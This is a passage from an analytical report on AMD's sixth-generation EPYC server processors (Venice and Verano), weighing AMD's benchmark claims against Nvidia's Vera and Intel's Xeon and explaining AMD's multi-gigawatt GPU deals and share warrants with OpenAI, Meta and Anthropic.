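AI agents add to the demand for all three. When someone asks a chatbot a question, nearly all the computing happens on the GPU. An agent given a task may search files, query a database, write a program, run it, and check whether it has permission to send the result somewhere, returning to the model between steps. According to a white paper by AMD (2026), most of this work runs as ordinary Linux programs, which need CPUs. These programs have many conditional steps and spend much of their time waiting for data, so GPUs run them poorly. When GPUs produce the steps of an agent's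 plan faster, the CPUs have more work to do in the same time.

For general services such as databases and web servers, AMD recommends the 9996 to large cloud companies and SP8 to businesses that care more about the price of the whole server. Venice-X will cover technical computing.

The high-frequency 9686F and 9586F suit host nodes, as does the 9G76, which AMD chose for Helios. Eighteen 9G76s cost about $209,000 at list price, roughly 4% of the reported price of a Helios rack, so a buyer would save little by choosing slower processors.

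Sandboxes need as many cores as possible at low power, so the 256-core 9996 is the obvious choice. It can run 512 threads at once, two per core. The Helion rack, AMD's design for agents, now holds up to 36,864 cores, about 4,000 more than AMD announced in October, and can run up to 73,728 threads.

Venice also has new ways to manage power, which often limits how many servers fit in a rack. One gives the processor and its memory a shared power budget, so that whichever is busier can draw more. Another keeps urgent work on fast cores while background jobs on the same chip run slowly. AMD estimates that with the right settings, a 35-kilowatt rack of servers with 9996 processors can host 18% more agents than with the default settings.

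#### The 1.8-fold claim for host nodes

AMD says a high-frequency Venice host can raise a language model's output on GPUs to as much as 1.8 times its output with a Turin host. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) explains how AMD arrived at this figure. AMD kept the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B, in the CPU's memory and streamed them to the GPU as needed. With a Turin host, the PCI Express link was the bottleneck, running at 89% to 95% of its limit. Venice's PCI Express 6.0 link doubles that limit, and AMD projected the 1.8 figure from the doubling.

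Most services keep the weights in the GPU's own memory, where the link to the CPU hardly affects decode speed, so they are unlikely to get anything close to a 1.8-times speedup. StorageReview cites a more ordinary case with existing hardware. On the same server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, a Turin host produced the first token 13% sooner on average than an Intel Xeon 6960P.

### AMD against Nvidia's Vera

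Vera is the CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, and Nvidia also sells it for servers without GPUs. It has 88 cores and runs 176 threads. Its cores use the Arm instruction set, while AMD's and Intel's use x86, so software compiled for one doesn't run directly on the other.

AMD and Nvidia began arguing about Nvidia's Vera processor before Venice was on sale. In May 2026 the hardware site Phoronix tested Vera and called it the most capable Arm processor it had tested, ahead of Xeon and EPYC in most workloads. But Phoronix ran the tests at Nvidia's headquarters under Nvidia's restrictions, according to TechSpot's *AMD claims next-gen Zen 6 server CPU will deliver 330% of Nvidia*. HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* adds that the EPYC in the comparison had only 64 cores, a third as many as AMD's largest processor at the time.

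AMD replied in June with an estimate that a rack of Venice servers would do 3.3 times as much work as a rack of Vera servers on the same 100 kilowatts. The projected lead ranged from 2.4 times in a general integer test to about four times in a database test. AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) shows that AMD had not tested Vera. Instead, it multiplied all its old results for Grace, Nvidia's previous CPU, by 1.63, the average improvement in a selection of Phoronix's tests, although real programs would not all have improved by the same amount. AMD also estimated each server's power from the ratings of its parts.

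AMD later updated the model with newer benchmarks and put Venice at 3.4 times Vera. HotHardware's *AMD Report Says Zen 6 EPYC Venice Smokes NVIDIA Vera* stressed that this was still a calculation, not a measurement of two physical racks.

#### 256 cores against 88

The best of AMD's comparisons uses SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of test programs. Its "integer rate" test runs many copies of each program at once and measures how much work the whole machine gets through. In July AMD compiled the programs for Venice with GCC 15.2, the same compiler version Nvidia had used for its published Vera result. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the scores and power ratings.

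| Measure | Two EPYC 9996 | Two Vera | Venice compared with Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC integer rate score | 2,070 | 925 | 2.24 times |
| Cores | 512 | 176 | 2.9 times |
| Rated CPU power | 1,200 W | 900 W | 1.33 times |
| Score per core | 4.0 | 5.3 | 23% less |
| Score per rated watt | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 times |

A buyer with a huge number of separate jobs, such as a cloud company renting out small virtual machines, would get more than twice as much work from each Venice processor as from each Vera. But each Vera core did more work in this test than each core of the 9996. That matters when an agent is waiting for a single program that runs on one core, because the other 255 don't make it faster. The 2.24-fold figure is therefore a fair measure of the chip's total capacity, but not of how quickly a task will finish.

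AMD's 96-core model is a much closer match for Vera. AMD first claimed a lead of about 10% per core, then reran the test with Nvidia's compiler and settings and got a lead of 20%. With 96 cores against Vera's 88, the whole processor is about 31% faster. But Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia* reports that the 96-core part had a power budget of 600 watts in this test, a third more than Vera's rating, so performance per rated watt is about equal.

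In September AMD published a white paper with the results for each SPEC program. Tom's Hardware found two problems with them. AMD had switched to a newer compiler, GCC 16.1, while Vera's results came from GCC 15.2, and newer compilers can produce faster programs. AMD had also tested a 9996 with 160 of its cores disabled, a configuration nobody can buy, instead of a real 96-core model. If AMD left all eight chiplets active, each remaining core had nearly three times the cache of a core in the 9686F. However, its clock speed would have been lower.

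Choosing another benchmark changes the result even more. With the older SPEC CPU 2017 and a different compiler for each company, AMD put the 9996 at 4,900 and Vera at 1,459, a lead of 3.4 times instead of 2.24. AMD's own compiler is good at optimizing for AMD's processors, which probably accounts for part of the difference. In the November announcement, AMD claimed "up to 3.7x more performance" than Vera. The best single figure of these is 2.24 because both companies used the same compiler.

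#### What AMD counts as an agent

AMD also says that Venice can host about 3.3 times as many agents per watt as Vera and 2.5 times as many as Intel's Xeon 6980P. There is no standard test for agents per watt. According to the footnotes in its July launch release, AMD counted each hardware thread as one agent and divided the total by the processor's rated power, which makes the claim easy to reproduce.

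| Processor | Threads | Rated power | Threads per watt | Cores per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice, 256 cores at 400 W | 512 | 400 W | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Venice, 256 cores at 600 W | 512 | 600 W | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| EPYC 9965 (Turin) | 384 | 500 W | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 256 | 500 W | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 300 W | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia Vera | 176 | 450 W | 0.39 | 0.20 |

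AMD's 3.3 is 1.28 divided by 0.39. AMD set the power to 400 watts, the bottom of the 9996's range. At the default 600 watts, the lead over Vera falls to 2.2 times. A lower setting always raises the score on this measure, because the number of threads stays the same even though the cores slow down.

Counting threads also favors processors that run two per core. Arm's AGI CPU runs one thread per core, so each thread has a whole core to itself. It has slightly more cores per watt than Venice at 600 watts. A real agent may need several threads for a few seconds and then none while it waits for the model, so the number of agents a server can host will often depend on its memory.

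AMD's figures for rack density have a similar weakness. Its July slides show 49,152 cores in a Venice rack and 22,528 in a Vera rack, a ratio of 2.2. StorageReview found in the endnotes that the Venice rack draws 269 kilowatts and the Vera rack 185, so Venice has only 1.5 times as many cores per kilowatt. AMD's 100-kilowatt model gives a ratio of 2.08, but it assumes that a two-processor Venice server needs 41% more power than a Vera server, while the full-rack totals imply 94% more per processor.

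### AMD against Intel's Xeon 6980P

The Xeon 6980P is a 128-core, 500-watt processor from 2024. AMD could buy one and test it, so these comparisons rely less on estimates. AMD estimates that the 9996 scores 4,900 in SPEC CPU 2017, against a published 2,510 for the Xeon, with each company's best compiler. The list prices are close, at $14,904 and $13,955, so AMD claims about twice the performance per dollar. Intel originally charged $17,800 for the Xeon.

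Here are AMD's results for individual programs, with the Xeon 6980P as 1.0.

| Workload | EPYC 9996 |
|---|---|
| NGINX (web server) | 3.7 |
| MongoDB (database) | 3.5 |
| GROMACS (molecular simulation) | 3.1 |
| Redis (in-memory database) | 2.9 |
| WRF (weather model) | 2.9 |
| MySQL (database) | 2.6 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 2.5 |
| Java server programs | 2.4 |
| Quantum Espresso (materials science) | 1.8 |

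The 9996 has twice as many cores as the Xeon, so a result of 2.0 would mean equal work per core. The 9996 exceeds 2.0 in every program except Quantum Espresso. In the scientific tests, AMD gave the Xeon fast MRDIMMs too, so a lack of memory bandwidth on Intel's chip doesn't explain the results.

AMD also compared the Xeon with a Venice that has the same core count (128) and power rating (500 watts), and Venice was 1.3 times as fast. The EPYC 9756 fits that description and costs about 10% less than the Xeon at list price. This comparison is more useful than the one with the flagship for buyers whose software can't use 256 cores.

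### Independent reviews

Reviewers published their own tests in November, and the results mostly support AMD's claims against Intel. Phoronix tested the 9996 in a wide range of programs, and Centrum.cz's *Testy* reports that it was on average at least twice as fast as the Xeon 6980P, even though the average includes programs that can't use 512 threads.

Phoronix also measured power in nine workloads. The 9996 did between 1.95 and 4.31 times as much work per watt as the Xeon, averaging 2.75. The 9996 is twice as fast and is rated at 600 watts to the Xeon's 500, which would suggest a smaller advantage. Rated power is therefore a poor guide to efficiency in practice, and AMD's estimates comparing its processors with Vera depend on it.

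Across all the tests, the 96-core 9686F was a surprising 16% faster than the previous generation's 192-core EPYC 9965, and its list price is 23% lower. Programs that need a few fast cores raise its average, and a company that rents out cores would still want the larger chip. But many businesses run a similar mix of programs and may find the 9686F a better buy than the flagship.

Tom's Hardware ran more than 100 benchmarks on the same two models. In the SPEC CPU 2026 integer rate test, a server with two 9996 processors was 93% faster than one with two 9965s. AMD had measured a gain of 78% in its own runs. The 9996 has a third more cores, so each core delivered about 45% more in the Tom's Hardware test. The new design and the doubled memory bandwidth and cache per core contributed to that gain.

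Tom's Hardware found that Venice often beat Vera, sometimes by a very wide margin, though Vera remained competitive in some tests. The 9686F was strongest in scientific computing. Nobody can yet compare the two on performance per dollar, because Nvidia hasn't published a price for Vera.

### The case for Intel and Arm

AMD is comparing a new chip with an old Intel one. Intel's next large-core Xeon, Diamond Rapids, is due in 2027, and Tom's Hardware expects it to narrow the gap. Intel also sells the Xeon 6+, with up to 288 efficiency cores, for customers who want density, but XPU.pub thinks those cores fall short of Zen 6c in both clock speed and work per cycle. Still, Intel has a very large customer base, and demand for server CPUs is high enough that it can sell processors that do worse in benchmarks.

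Intel's recent Xeons have dedicated circuits for the matrix arithmetic in AI models, which Venice lacks. In Phoronix's tests with OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running such models, these circuits put Intel ahead in only a few cases, and Venice's ordinary cores were faster in most of the others, sometimes several times faster. AMD plans to add matrix instructions in its Zen 7 generation in 2028.

The Arm-based rivals are a more serious long-term problem for AMD. Nvidia says Vera wins in its own tests, which use different programs and limits, and HotHardware thinks it quite possible that Vera will be better for some workloads. Amazon designs its own Arm processor, Graviton5, which was 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as the Xeon in AMD's cloud tests. Venice was well ahead of Graviton5, but Amazon may still prefer its own chip because it avoids paying AMD's margin.

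AMD's main answer is that leaving x86 takes a lot of work. It argues in its white paper that companies have billions of lines of code that they wrote, tested and certified for x86. Moving to Arm can mean changing source code, checking every library a program depends on, getting software suppliers' approval again and running two kinds of server side by side for a while. AMD says many of the difficulties occur outside the program itself, in drivers, test systems and monitoring tools. It adds that most of the tools AI agents call are existing x86 programs.

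This is a strong argument for a bank or an airline with decades of old software. It is weaker for the largest cloud companies, which have already moved much of their own software to Arm, and for new agent services that can support both x86 and Arm from the start. AMD also competes by selling different processors for sandboxes, host nodes and databases, while Nvidia offers one CPU for everything.

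XPU.pub expects few customers to choose directly between Vera and Venice. Vera uses low-power memory and is mostly paired with Nvidia's GPUs. AMD's closest equivalent is Verano.

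## Verano: the processor due in 2027

Verano, whose product name is EPYC 9006 LP, is a sixth-generation EPYC processor that AMD designed to work beside GPUs. AMD plans to use it as the host node in the rack that follows Helios, together with MI500 GPUs. Verano has the same Zen 6 cores as Venice and is made on the same TSMC process, N2P, but it uses a type of memory developed for phones, has faster links to GPUs and needs its own socket.

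According to ServerNews, Verano's only job is to get data to the GPUs on time. But StorageReview reports that AMD expects a few customers to use it in ordinary servers where performance per watt matters most. Most buyers of general-purpose servers will still want Venice, which has more cores, more memory bandwidth and a much wider choice of models.

### Six compute chiplets and four memory dies

Verano has up to six compute chiplets, compared with eight in the largest Venice processors. The chiplets come in the same two types as Venice's, with either 12 fast cores or 32 dense cores. Verano therefore has up to 72 fast cores with 288 megabytes of L3 cache, or up to 192 dense cores with 768 megabytes.

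Verano has two input-output dies in the middle of its package. In the large Venice processors, the equivalent dies also contain the memory controllers. For Verano, AMD moved the controllers to four separate dies, each with six memory channels. Hardwareluxx points out that AMD can then develop the memory controllers independently of the other dies.

Verano's core count caused some confusion before November 2026. In July, AMD listed only the 72-core version. After it first showed the processor publicly, at the OCP Global Summit on October 12, reports gave a maximum of 192 cores, and IT之家 (2026) noted that the two figures disagreed. Tom's Hardware France counted eight compute dies on the sample and thought they looked like the 12-core type, which would make 96 cores, or 192 in a two-processor server. ServerNews later explained that only six of the eight dies are working chiplets, and the other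 two are "mechanical" dies that do no computing. The 192 cores therefore fit in one processor, as six chiplets of 32.

Verano's socket is called SB1. It first appeared in a cooler maker's product listing and is smaller than both Venice sockets, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's EPYC Verano AI host CPU will reportedly use a special SB1*. ServerNews puts the platform's power limit at 500 watts. A customer can't upgrade a Helios tray by replacing its Venice processor with a Verano, because the two use different sockets and memory.

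Tom's Hardware suggested that AMD might sell only one or a few Verano models. A rack with a fixed number of GPUs needs a fixed amount of CPU power, memory and connections, and Nvidia keeps its range of host processors small for that reason.

### Phone memory in a server

LPDDR5X is low-power memory developed for phones and other mobile devices. It runs at a lower voltage than DDR5, the usual server memory, but still transfers data quickly. Device makers normally solder it to the main circuit board. In a data center, this means one failed memory chip could force the operator to scrap a whole board.

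SOCAMM2, a new module type, makes LPDDR5X replaceable. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have announced or shown versions. The module measures 86 by 14 millimeters, compared with 133 by 31 for a standard server module, according to Hardwareluxx. It lies flat on the board and connects through 694 contacts on its underside. AMD's *A Look Ahead* (2026) says the flat shape improves airflow and allows simpler liquid-cooled plates.

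In the same post, AMD concedes that LPDDR5X is less reliable than DDR5. Phones don't run around the clock for years, so their memory never needed the same protection against errors. Server modules can correct errors both inside each memory chip and across the whole module, and many systems can keep working after a component fails. Memory makers are adding some of these protections to SOCAMM2, but AMD expects the modules to suit only certain uses at first, mainly those where the software can recover from faults itself. It expects DDR5 and its successors to remain the standard for general-purpose servers "for years to come".

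AI training fits this description fairly well, because a training program can restart from its last checkpoint. But a restart wastes time on every GPU working on the job, so a memory fault in a host processor does more harm there than in most servers.

### Why half of Venice's bandwidth is enough

AMD gives Verano's memory bandwidth as about 0.8 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews. The fastest supported memory makes 8.533 billion transfers per second, and the total follows if each channel is 32 bits, or 4 bytes, wide:

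24 channels × 4 bytes × 8.533 billion transfers per second = 819 billion bytes per second

Hardwareluxx warned that the number of channels alone doesn't determine bandwidth, because LPDDR5X organizes its channels differently from DDR5. Verano's channels must be wider than 2 bytes, since 2-byte channels would provide only 410 gigabytes per second, less than the total AMD gives.

The table compares Verano with the large-socket Venice and with Nvidia's Vera. The figures for bandwidth per core are calculated from the other rows.

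| Measure | Verano | Venice (SP7) | Nvidia Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cores | 72 fast or 192 dense | 96 fast or 256 dense | 88 |
| Memory type | LPDDR5X | DDR5 | LPDDR5X |
| Memory bandwidth | 819 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s (1,024 with conventional modules) | 1,200 GB/s |
| Bandwidth per core | 11.4 or 4.3 GB/s | 17.1 or 6.4 GB/s | 13.6 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 500 W | 600 W | 450 W |
| Availability | Second half of 2027 | November 2026 | 2026 |

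Verano has 24 memory channels to Venice's 16 but only half the bandwidth, because each channel is half as wide and runs at two-thirds of the speed. AMD says Verano's memory, in return, uses 30% to 40% less power than DDR5 modules of comparable bandwidth. That saving comes from the type of memory, so moving less data should reduce power further.

A host node can manage with less memory bandwidth because the GPUs keep the model in their own, far faster HBM. AMD's test behind the 1.8-fold claim for Venice streamed a model's weights to a GPU, which is unusually heavy work for a host's memory. Even then, StorageReview reports, memory reads on the Turin host stayed below 10% of their theoretical limit. More memory bandwidth would not have made that system faster.

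The power saving is modest for a single rack. Hardwareluxx cites an Intel figure of 16.5 watts for one 64-gigabyte server memory module of an older, slower type. Sixteen such modules would provide the one terabyte in a Helios tray and draw 264 watts. Cutting that by 30% to 40% would save about 80 to 105 watts per tray, or 1.4 to 1.9 kilowatts across 18 trays, which is less than 1% of what a Helios rack draws. Newer, faster modules probably use more power, so the real saving could be larger.

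Across a gigawatt of such racks, the same saving would be roughly 6 to 8 megawatts, enough to run another 25 to 30 racks. For a customer that can't get more electricity, those extra racks are worth far more than the money saved on power.

### Faster links between CPU and GPU

Verano has 96 lanes for external connections, which can run as standard PCI Express 6.0 at 64 gigabits per second each. Connections to AMD's own GPUs can instead use xGMI, the form of Infinity Fabric that links separate chips, at up to 112 gigabits per second per lane. ServerNews notes that this is close to the speed of PCI Express 7.0, the next version of the standard. AMD doesn't have to wait for the industry to adopt a faster standard because it designs the chips at both ends of the link.

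At Verano's top rate, the 16 lanes between a Helios GPU and its CPU would carry 224 gigabytes per second in each direction instead of 128, a 75% increase. Filling a GPU with 432 gigabytes from CPU memory would take about 1.9 seconds instead of 3.4. These figures are only illustrative because AMD hasn't published the number of lanes for each MI500.

Services that often switch between models would gain the most, but the faster links would leave Verano with little memory bandwidth to spare. If one processor served four GPUs, as in Helios, and all four read from its memory at full speed, they would need 896 gigabytes per second, slightly more than the 819 its memory can supply. The four GPUs in a Helios tray need at most 512, half of what Venice provides even with conventional modules. Verano's memory bandwidth is therefore about right for its links, and would limit transfers only in the unusual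 case where every GPU loads data at once.

### The MI500 rack

AMD has published few details of the rack that will use Verano, which XPU.pub calls "Helios 500". On the August 2026 earnings call, Lisa Su said it would have larger scale-up domains than Helios and would use both copper and optical links, GamesBeat reported. A larger domain would let more than 72 GPUs work together as one. Copper cables can carry high-speed signals only a short distance, so AMD probably needs the optical links to connect GPUs that are farther apart.

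The exact number of GPUs in the rack is still unknown. Shilov noticed in 2025 that AMD's picture of the rack had more compute trays than Helios. The same year, TechRadar's *Here is a glimpse of the absurdly powerful AI rack* put the expected total at 144 GPUs. AMD doesn't appear to have confirmed that number, and the design could have changed since.

The ratio of CPUs to GPUs is also open. With one 72-core Verano for every four GPUs, each GPU would have 18 CPU cores, down from 24 in the reference Helios rack. At the same ratio, the 192-core version would give each GPU 48 slower cores, which might suit customers who want to run more of an AI agent's work in the same rack.

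Su also said the MI500 would keep AMD on track to increase inference performance more than 2,000-fold in four years, or nearly sevenfold a year. Peak FP4 speed rose only fourfold from the MI355X to the MI455X, so faster arithmetic alone can't explain the gain. AMD must also be counting on larger scale-up networks, faster memory and better software. The claim will be hard to judge until AMD publishes measurements from a complete rack.

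### Has Verano been delayed?

AMD gave 2027 as the date for the Verano rack at its November 2025 analyst day, and described Verano as "available in 2027" in an April 2026 post on LPDDR5X. The May 2026 statements that led some people to expect Verano sooner gave no year. At the July launch event, AMD narrowed the date to the second half of 2027, according to StorageReview and Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*. AMD repeated that date in November.

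Hardwareluxx concluded in November that AMD had delayed Verano, writing that a launch in the first half of 2027 was still the plan at the October OCP summit. It didn't attribute the earlier date to any AMD executive or document. Tom's Hardware France and IT之家 also covered the summit, and both gave the launch date only as 2027. Tom's Hardware had already reported a second-half launch in its article about the SB1 socket, shortly before the summit opened.

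The first-half date may have come from a mix-up over sockets. AMD plans to ship the smaller SP8 version of Venice in the first half of 2027, and both Tom's Hardware in July and Tom's Hardware France in October wrongly said Verano would use SP8. If AMD did promise the first half in October, it must have brought forward the date it gave in July and then changed its mind within weeks. That is possible, but there is no good evidence for it. The dates that can be traced to AMD show no delay to Verano.

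The schedule still leaves little room for delay, because AMD has promised the next rack for 2027 and the rack needs Verano. If the processor is ready only near the end of the year, even a short delay would push the rack into 2028.

### Verano and Nvidia's Vera

Verano is the AMD processor most similar to Nvidia's Vera. Both support up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X memory on SOCAMM2 modules, and each connects to its maker's GPUs through a proprietary link.

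Vera has almost 50% more memory bandwidth than Verano. Part of the difference is speed, since Vera's memory makes 9.6 billion transfers per second. The rest must come from a wider connection, equivalent to 32 of Verano's channels, while Verano has 24. Verano has the advantage of x86 compatibility, and its dense version can offer more than twice as many cores as Vera. Nobody outside AMD has published a test of Verano, so it isn't yet possible to say which processor is the better host.

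Nvidia also sells Vera for servers without GPUs, a market AMD mostly serves with Venice, so comparing only Verano and Vera would leave out much of what each company sells.

Madhu Rangarajan, an AMD vice president for server products, didn't consider Verano by itself a competitor to Vera, according to an interview with The Register that ServerNews quoted. Rangarajan thought the fair comparison was between Verano with AMD's GPUs and Vera with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

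That is sensible for a chip meant mainly to keep GPUs busy, because buyers pay for the output of the whole rack. It is also convenient for AMD, because Verano's fast version has fewer cores and less memory bandwidth than Vera. For much of 2026, AMD compared Venice with Vera chip against chip, in tests where Venice's much higher core count helped.

By the second half of 2027, the Vera Rubin NVL72 will be about a year old. Shilov expected AMD's next rack to compete with Kyber, a larger Nvidia system with 144 packages of the more powerful Rubin Ultra GPU. If Nvidia delivers Kyber on time, knowing that AMD's rack beats the NVL72 won't help buyers much in choosing between AMD's rack and Kyber.

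## October 2025 to November 2026: the large customers and AMD's deals with them

AMD's forecast of tens of billions of dollars in AI revenue for 2027 depends on a few very large customers. Between October 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic announced plans to use a combined total of up to 14 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. AMD has described orders for two gigawatts as binding. To win the two largest contracts, AMD offered OpenAI and Meta its own shares for almost nothing. In 2026 it also began investing in its customers.

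### What a gigawatt of GPUs means

At up to 245 kilowatts per Helios rack, one gigawatt would power about 4,080 racks with 294,000 GPUs, or about 3,640 racks if it also has to cover cooling and other losses of 12%. At the reported price of about $5.25 million per rack, the equipment would cost $19 billion to $21 billion per gigawatt, not counting the building. AMD would receive only part of this, because the companies that build the racks take a share.

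AMD's guidance is consistent with this estimate. Finance chief Jean Hu told analysts in February 2026 that the Meta contract should bring in "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", Tom's Hardware reported. The contracts run for several years and cover later GPUs too, so the price per gigawatt will change.

### OpenAI: six gigawatts, one of them firm

On October 6, 2025, AMD and OpenAI announced an agreement under which OpenAI planned to install six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting with one gigawatt of the MI450 series in the second half of 2026. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the US securities regulator that day, shows that OpenAI is bound to buy only the first gigawatt. OpenAI can decide later whether to buy the other five, but if it doesn't, it loses the AMD shares that come with them.

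OpenAI may buy the GPUs itself or through approved third parties, such as a cloud company that would buy the racks and rent them to OpenAI. That option matters because OpenAI was losing a lot of money when it signed. According to Futuriom's *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal* (2025), OpenAI had told investors to expect about $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and no profit until 2029, by which time it could have used up $115 billion. One gigawatt of Helios racks would cost roughly one and a half times OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue.

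At the Helios launch in July 2026, AMD narrowed the start date, saying OpenAI expected to bring its first racks online in the fourth quarter and speed up deployment through 2027. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's computing strategy, said at the event that OpenAI would also use AMD's MI500 GPUs, according to The Straits Times.

### Oracle: 50,000 GPUs

Oracle's cloud business signed up next. In its third-quarter results, AMD (2025) announced that Oracle would offer the first publicly available AI supercluster built on Helios, starting with 50,000 MI450 GPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 694 racks drawing 170 megawatts.

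The 50,000 GPUs are for Oracle's first installation. AMD doesn't appear to have published a larger total or said how much of the order is binding. Oracle would rent these GPUs out, so any later orders depend on how many of its customers want AMD hardware.

AMD hasn't named the third parties that may buy on OpenAI's behalf. If Oracle is one of them, some of its GPUs could count toward OpenAI's six gigawatts, and adding up all the announced deals would count those GPUs twice.

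### Meta: up to six gigawatts and a custom GPU

On February 24, 2026, AMD and Meta announced a contract of the same maximum size, up to six gigawatts over several GPU generations. AMD expected to begin shipping equipment for the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. Meta will start with a custom GPU based on the MI450 design and adapted to Meta's workloads. The hardware was still in validation when the companies signed.

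The Meta deal amends a purchase agreement that the two companies have had since May 2023. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), Meta made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt, directly or through third parties. Lisa Su told analysts that the Meta and OpenAI agreements don't overlap, MarketBeat reported, so the firm gigawatt in each agreement is a separate order.

Fortune (2026) reported that the contract could be worth more than $100 billion, while Reuters gave a maximum of $60 billion over five years in a story Business Standard carried as *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*. For six gigawatts, $60 billion is $10 billion per gigawatt, the lowest amount that could count as "double-digit billions". Hu's wording and the reported rack price both suggest a total closer to Fortune's figure, if Meta buys all six gigawatts.

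Meta didn't choose AMD over Nvidia. Days earlier it had announced a long-term agreement to use millions of Nvidia chips.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

By May 2026, AMD had firm commitments for two gigawatts as well as Oracle's installation, and Su told investors that more customers were discussing multi-gigawatt deals. On July 22, AMD and Anthropic announced the first such deal, under which Anthropic would install up to two gigawatts of MI455X GPUs in Helios racks (AMD, 2026). Installation of the first gigawatt begins in the first half of 2027. Neither company appears to have said how much of the order is binding.

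According to Tom's Hardware, the announcement was the first confirmation that Anthropic was already running MI355X GPUs. AMD also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, whereas its deals with OpenAI and Meta let those companies acquire AMD stock.

At the July launch, AMD named Microsoft as one of the companies that had chosen Helios, along with Oracle and smaller cloud providers such as Vultr and TensorWave. By November, Microsoft was also among the first companies running workloads on the racks, according to Observer. But no order size, delivery schedule or equity arrangement for Microsoft seems to be public, and there is no evidence yet of a contract on the scale of OpenAI's or Meta's.

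| Customer | Announced | Maximum size | Known firm order | First date given | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | 1 GW | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Oracle | October 2025 | Not published | Not published (50,000 GPUs planned) | Third quarter of 2026 | None known |
| Meta | February 2026 | 6 GW | 1 GW | Second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
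| Anthropic | July 2026 | 2 GW | Not published | First half of 2027 | AMD invests up to $5 billion |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | None known |

### How the warrants work

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. OpenAI and Meta each hold a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent per share. Each company has to earn its shares in portions, called tranches, and each tranche involves several steps.

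1. The customer buys enough GPUs. OpenAI's first tranche vests, or becomes earned, after AMD delivers the first gigawatt. Meta's vests when AMD ships it. The last tranche requires purchases of all six gigawatts.
2. AMD's share price reaches a set level. The level rises from tranche to tranche, up to $600 for the last one.
3. The customer meets further technical and commercial conditions. AMD describes OpenAI's as the milestones needed to put its GPUs into service at scale.
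4. The customer exercises the warrant, either by paying one cent per share or by giving up a few of the shares instead.

The OpenAI and Meta warrants both have share-price conditions, with the same final threshold of $600. AMD's February filing gives the threshold for Meta, so Reuters was wrong to report that only OpenAI's warrant has such conditions.

OpenAI's warrant expires on October 5, 2030, and Meta's on February 23, 2031. OpenAI loses any shares it hasn't fully earned by its expiry date, or sooner if AMD ends the supply contract because OpenAI broke it. To earn all their shares, the two customers would have to buy 12 gigawatts in a little over four years from the autumn of 2026. If all of that were Helios racks, AMD's partners would have to build more than 200 a week for these two customers alone. Nvidia and its partners have already produced about 1,000 racks a week, so the industry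 can build that fast, but AMD's suppliers have never done so.

Both customers can sell the shares on the open market once they have exercised the warrants, subject to securities law and some limits in the agreements.

#### What a gigawatt is worth in AMD shares

AMD removed the vesting schedule from the public copy of OpenAI's warrant, so outsiders don't know how many shares vest with each gigawatt. The following example assumes six equal tranches and a share price of $540, close to AMD's price around the time of its November 2026 results.

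1. One-sixth of 160 million is about 26.7 million shares.
2. At one cent each, the customer pays about $267,000 for them.
3. At $540 each, the shares are worth $14.4 billion.

The customer would therefore get back shares worth about two-thirds of the $21.4 billion that a gigawatt of Helios racks costs at the reported price. That fraction depends heavily on AMD's share price.

| AMD share price | Shares for one gigawatt | All 160 million shares | One gigawatt's shares as a percentage of rack cost |
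|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $5.3 billion | $32 billion | 25% |
| $400 | $10.7 billion | $64 billion | 50% |
| $540 | $14.4 billion | $86.4 billion | 67% |
| $600 | $16 billion | $96 billion | 75% |

The $540 row overstates what a customer could collect at that price, because the last tranche requires a share price of $600. The first row is closer to what the deals were worth when AMD signed them. AMD's shares cost less than $234 at the start of 2026, and the warrants have become much more valuable since then.

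At $540 each, the shares for one gigawatt could be worth more than AMD's gross profit on the hardware. AMD's average gross margin of about 55% would give it $11.8 billion on $21.4 billion of sales, and Hu has said that the MI450's margin is below the average. AMD issues the shares instead of paying cash, so its existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company.

AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter gives 1,632 million shares outstanding in July. If OpenAI and Meta both exercised their warrants in full, each would receive 160 million shares, bringing the total to 1,952 million. Each would then own about 8% of AMD, and together they would own 16.4%. Press reports that give each customer "up to 10%" divide its 160 million shares by the current number of shares. For each existing share to keep its value, AMD as a whole would have to be worth almost 20% more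 than it would have been without the deals.

### The $1.1 billion charge

The warrants can reduce AMD's reported revenue. US accounting rules normally treat shares given to a customer as a discount, so the seller estimates their value on the grant date and subtracts that amount from revenue as it delivers the products. If the seller has to treat the warrant as a liability, it also revalues the warrant every quarter and reports the change as a separate gain or loss.

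If AMD sells a customer $100 of hardware and grants it shares worth $10 at the time, AMD reports $90 of revenue. If the shares are worth $27 when the customer earns them, the $17 increase reduces AMD's profit but not its revenue. OpenAI and AMD also agreed in their warrant to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes.

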